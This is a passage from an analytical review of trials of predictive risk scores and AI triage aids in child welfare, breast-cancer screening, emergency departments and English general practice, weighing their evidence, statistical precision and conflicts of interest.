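This evidence is encouraging but fragile. The researchers registered their hospital outcomes in the AEA RCT Registry in September 2022, before receiving the records, but didn't specify how to combine the outcomes. Counting each relevant visit once gives a fall of 13%, with a p-value of 0.10. The trial also found no clear change in how often people reported the children again or the agency removed them, although it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

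Better choices among the scored families could also have come at the expense of the others, because the same teams handled both groups and the county can investigate only so many families. Grimon and Mills checked whether children without a score did worse on days when more of the other families had one. They found no sign of this, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

#### Differences between groups

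Without the score, harm was higher among girls, Hispanic children and children in low-income families, and apparently among Black children. The estimated gaps were 50% to 80% smaller with the score, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to an error in how they used a statistical command.

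The trial also suggests that the score reduced needless investigations of Black families. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, while teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children, so few that a percentage can be off by 20 points in either direction.

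#### How the score might have helped

The explanation seems to be that teams with the score chose better among families with similar scores, since they didn't investigate more of the high-scoring children. Children they left uninvestigated later had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower than uninvestigated children in the control group. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when teams didn't have the score, even though the investigators didn't normally know the score.

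The teams' notes may help explain why. When staff had the score, they more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words about time, such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarized the family's history, so staff could focus more on what had changed. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes. Staff may also have considered whether a visit would help, not just how high the risk was. But the researchers can't rule out that seeing a score, whatever its value, simply reminded staff to think about family history.

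The size of the effect is harder to explain. If the 70% of children whom teams didn't investigate had 0.06 standard deviations less harm on average, the remaining 30% must have started with about 0.14 more potential harm than the investigated children in the control group. For average harm to fall by 0.05, they must also have ended up with about 0.03 less harm than those children. Each investigation would then have to prevent about 0.17 standard deviations more harm than one in the control group, which is over a third of the gap in harm between children the agency placed in foster care and those it didn't. This seems a lot to expect from redirecting visits, so the true effect may well be smaller than the estimate.

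#### The comparison with the algorithm alone

No group in the trial had its cases decided by the score alone, because state law requires an investigation for some allegations regardless of the family's history. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of control-group children with the highest scores.

When staff made the same decision as this rule would have, the researchers used the child's actual outcome. For the other cases, they made assumptions that favour the algorithm. When staff investigated but the rule would not have called for it, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without a visit. When the rule would have called for an investigation but staff did not carry one out, the researchers subtracted an assumed benefit, trying a range of values.

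Staff with the score did slightly better than this best case for the algorithm, unless the assumed benefit of a visit was very large. The difference was not statistically significant at any realistic value of that benefit, so the trial does not establish whether people using the score protect children better than the score alone would. However, the score alone would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than staff without the score did.

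The researchers also considered adding a rule that staff must investigate the highest scores, as Allegheny County's tool does by default. Among children who scored 20 but whom teams did not investigate, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score and 0.1 above when they could. Showing staff the score may therefore already achieve much of what such a rule could, though this comparison, too, narrowly missed statistical significance.

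### Higher scores and more placements in Northampton County

In a second trial, staff responded differently to a risk score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised access to a score for 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. When the supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny could see the score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster-care placements, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes.

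In Northampton County, the extra help and intervention went to the children with the highest scores. In Colorado, high-scoring children got no more investigations than before, and any benefit came from staff making better choices among children with the same score. Another county can't assume its staff would respond in either way, because the response probably depends on what the score contains, what else staff know and which decision they are making.

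Fewer later reports could mean less abuse, but they could also mean that the agency placed more children in foster care, away from the homes people were reporting. Suppose 300 of 1,000 high-risk children would be reported again. If the score leads the agency to place 30 more children, and 20 of those would have been among the 300, reports could fall by about 7% without any other child becoming safer.

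Reports are a doubtful measure of harm. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), from Allegheny County's human services department, explains that the county stopped predicting new reports because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. In Colorado, reports from the police fell by about 12% with the score while reports from school staff and other educators rose by about 8%, though chance could explain both. Hospital records are a better measure because they don't depend on anyone's decision to report a family, but they miss abuse that never leads to a hospital visit and a family's distress at being investigated.

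That distress is central to the case against such tools. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR, 2019) objected that Allegheny County's apparent success in reducing racial disparities consisted mostly of assigning risk scores to more children. It argued that an agency can narrow a racial gap by drawing in more white families without sparing any Black families.

The Colorado trial is partial evidence against this objection. Staff with the score investigated no more families overall, and the estimated rate for Black children fell by 13 percentage points, though that figure is imprecise. The Northampton result is closer to what NCCPR fears, because more of the highest-risk children went into foster care. Those placements could be wrong even if the county treated families of different races equally. To defend them, the county would need evidence that the additional children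 were in danger at home and did better elsewhere. A fall in reports is weak evidence of either.

### One radiologist or two

The largest of these trials used an AI risk score as a rule for how many radiologists read each breast-screening scan, instead of as advice that staff could ignore. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every scan. The trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to a system in which the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the scan. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

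Randomising individual women makes sense here because cancer detection depends much more on how carefully somebody reads a scan than on the scan's place in the queue. The shared queue would be a concern in a trial that measured how long women waited for their results.

The AI arrangement found more cancers without more false alarms:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
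| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

An *interval cancer* is one that screening doesn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so screening with AI counted as no worse. Gommers and her colleagues acknowledge that the trial was not large enough to show that it was better (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

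Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If each scan normally gets two readings, that leaves an average of 1.12 per scan, so about one scan in eight went to a second radiologist.

Lund University also reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. These counts and the sensitivities imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the group without AI. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be slow-growing cancers that would have appeared after the trial's two-year follow-up, and finding them early could help. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Chance could also account for part of the difference. All of these cancers count as successes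 in the sensitivity figure, so its increase from 73.8% to 80.5% may overstate how much women benefited.

The trial supports this package as a safe way to save radiologists' time. It can't separate the effect of assigning each scan to one or two readers from the effect of marking suspicious areas. It is also weaker evidence for routers that leave some people without human attention, because a radiologist still read every woman's scan.

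### Before and after in three emergency departments

Many services introduce a router everywhere at once and then compare the results with those from previous months. Taylor and colleagues took this approach in a 2025 study of an AI triage aid in three American emergency departments. The aid predicts each patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission, and recommends one of five urgency levels to the nurse, who makes the decision.

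Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, use the same data for an economic analysis. They compare visits in the 180 days before and after each department introduced the aid, 170,723 in total. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and they attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the aid after adjusting for other differences. The share of patients in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, which let staff send more patients through faster routes.

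The aid may well have caused much of this, since it should change triage levels. But the study had no comparison departments without the aid, and the Camden trial showed how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. Comparing one half of a year with the other also mixes in seasonal differences. The three departments started at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, which helps somewhat, but the pandemic was also changing how many people came to hospital in those years.

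The financial estimates are uncertain for the same reason. Levin and colleagues assume that the time saved caused the 9.6% rise in visits, and estimate that the hospitals' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most costs are fixed, or $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. Some of the extra patients would probably have come anyway. A shorter stay also doesn't show that the right patients moved to the less urgent levels, since a department could speed up by under-triaging people.

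Levin, Steinhart and Hinson, three of Taylor's co-authors on the economic paper, are affiliated with Danaher Diagnostics, part of the group that sells the aid. That doesn't make the results wrong, but because the study had no control group, they depend heavily on the choice of adjustments, and people with a stake in the product helped make that choice.

### The Patchs study in English general practice

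Patchs is an online form for patient requests that about 1,000 English GP practices were using in 2024. An optional AI feature flags requests that seem urgent and advises the patient what to do. The University of Manchester's *Evaluating the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Online Consultations* (2024) describes a plan to test this feature. At least 20 practices, chosen at random, would be offered it, and at least 20 others would carry on without it for a year. Both groups would then be compared with their own previous twelve months. Comparing trends before and after a change in this way is called a *controlled interrupted time series*. The design is strong because seasonal swings would affect both groups, and moving a patient up the queue at one practice can't delay patients at another.

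The main outcome is the share of urgent and emergency requests that a practice fails to resolve in time (48 hours for urgent requests, 24 for emergencies). In earlier data from 80 practices, staff judged 6.5% of requests to be urgent or emergencies, and about a quarter of those were not resolved in time.

The planned minimum is 2,928 such requests, or about 73 per practice. Patients at one practice share the same staff and habits, so their delays tend to be similar and each request adds less information. If 5% of the variation in delays comes from differences between practices, the 2,928 requests give about as much information as 635 unrelated ones. The trial could then estimate the difference in delays to within nearly 7 percentage points, compared with about 3 if all the requests were unrelated, and could miss a real fall from 25% to 20%. Comparing each practice with its own past should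 recover some of the lost precision.

The outcome has a weakness that randomisation can't fix, because practice staff decide which requests count as urgent and only staff in one group see the AI's flags. Suppose a practice has 100 urgent requests and 25 run late. The flags prompt staff to mark another 25 milder requests as urgent, and staff resolve all 25 on time. The share of delays falls from 25% to 20%, although nobody in the original 100 got help any sooner. To guard against this, clinicians who can't see the flags could judge the urgency of a random sample of requests from both groups.

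The researchers did not tell the control practices about the trial, in case missing out on the feature discouraged them from using Patchs at all. Control practices can still ask for the feature, and some practices that are offered it may not use it. Either would make the feature look less effective than it is. If only half of the practices offered the feature switched it on, a 5-point benefit would appear as 2.5 points.

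The chief investigator, Benjamin Brown, owns shares in Spectra Analytics, the company behind Patchs, and is its part-time chief medical officer. The protocol includes sensible safeguards, such as an independent steering committee, co-investigators without financial ties and an analysis plan published in advance. The university's researchers also don't learn which group had the AI until they finish the analysis.

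The trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024), listed a completion date of 30 April 2026 and still had no results in May 2026. Two months later, NHS England announced its national plan for a different tool in the NHS App.
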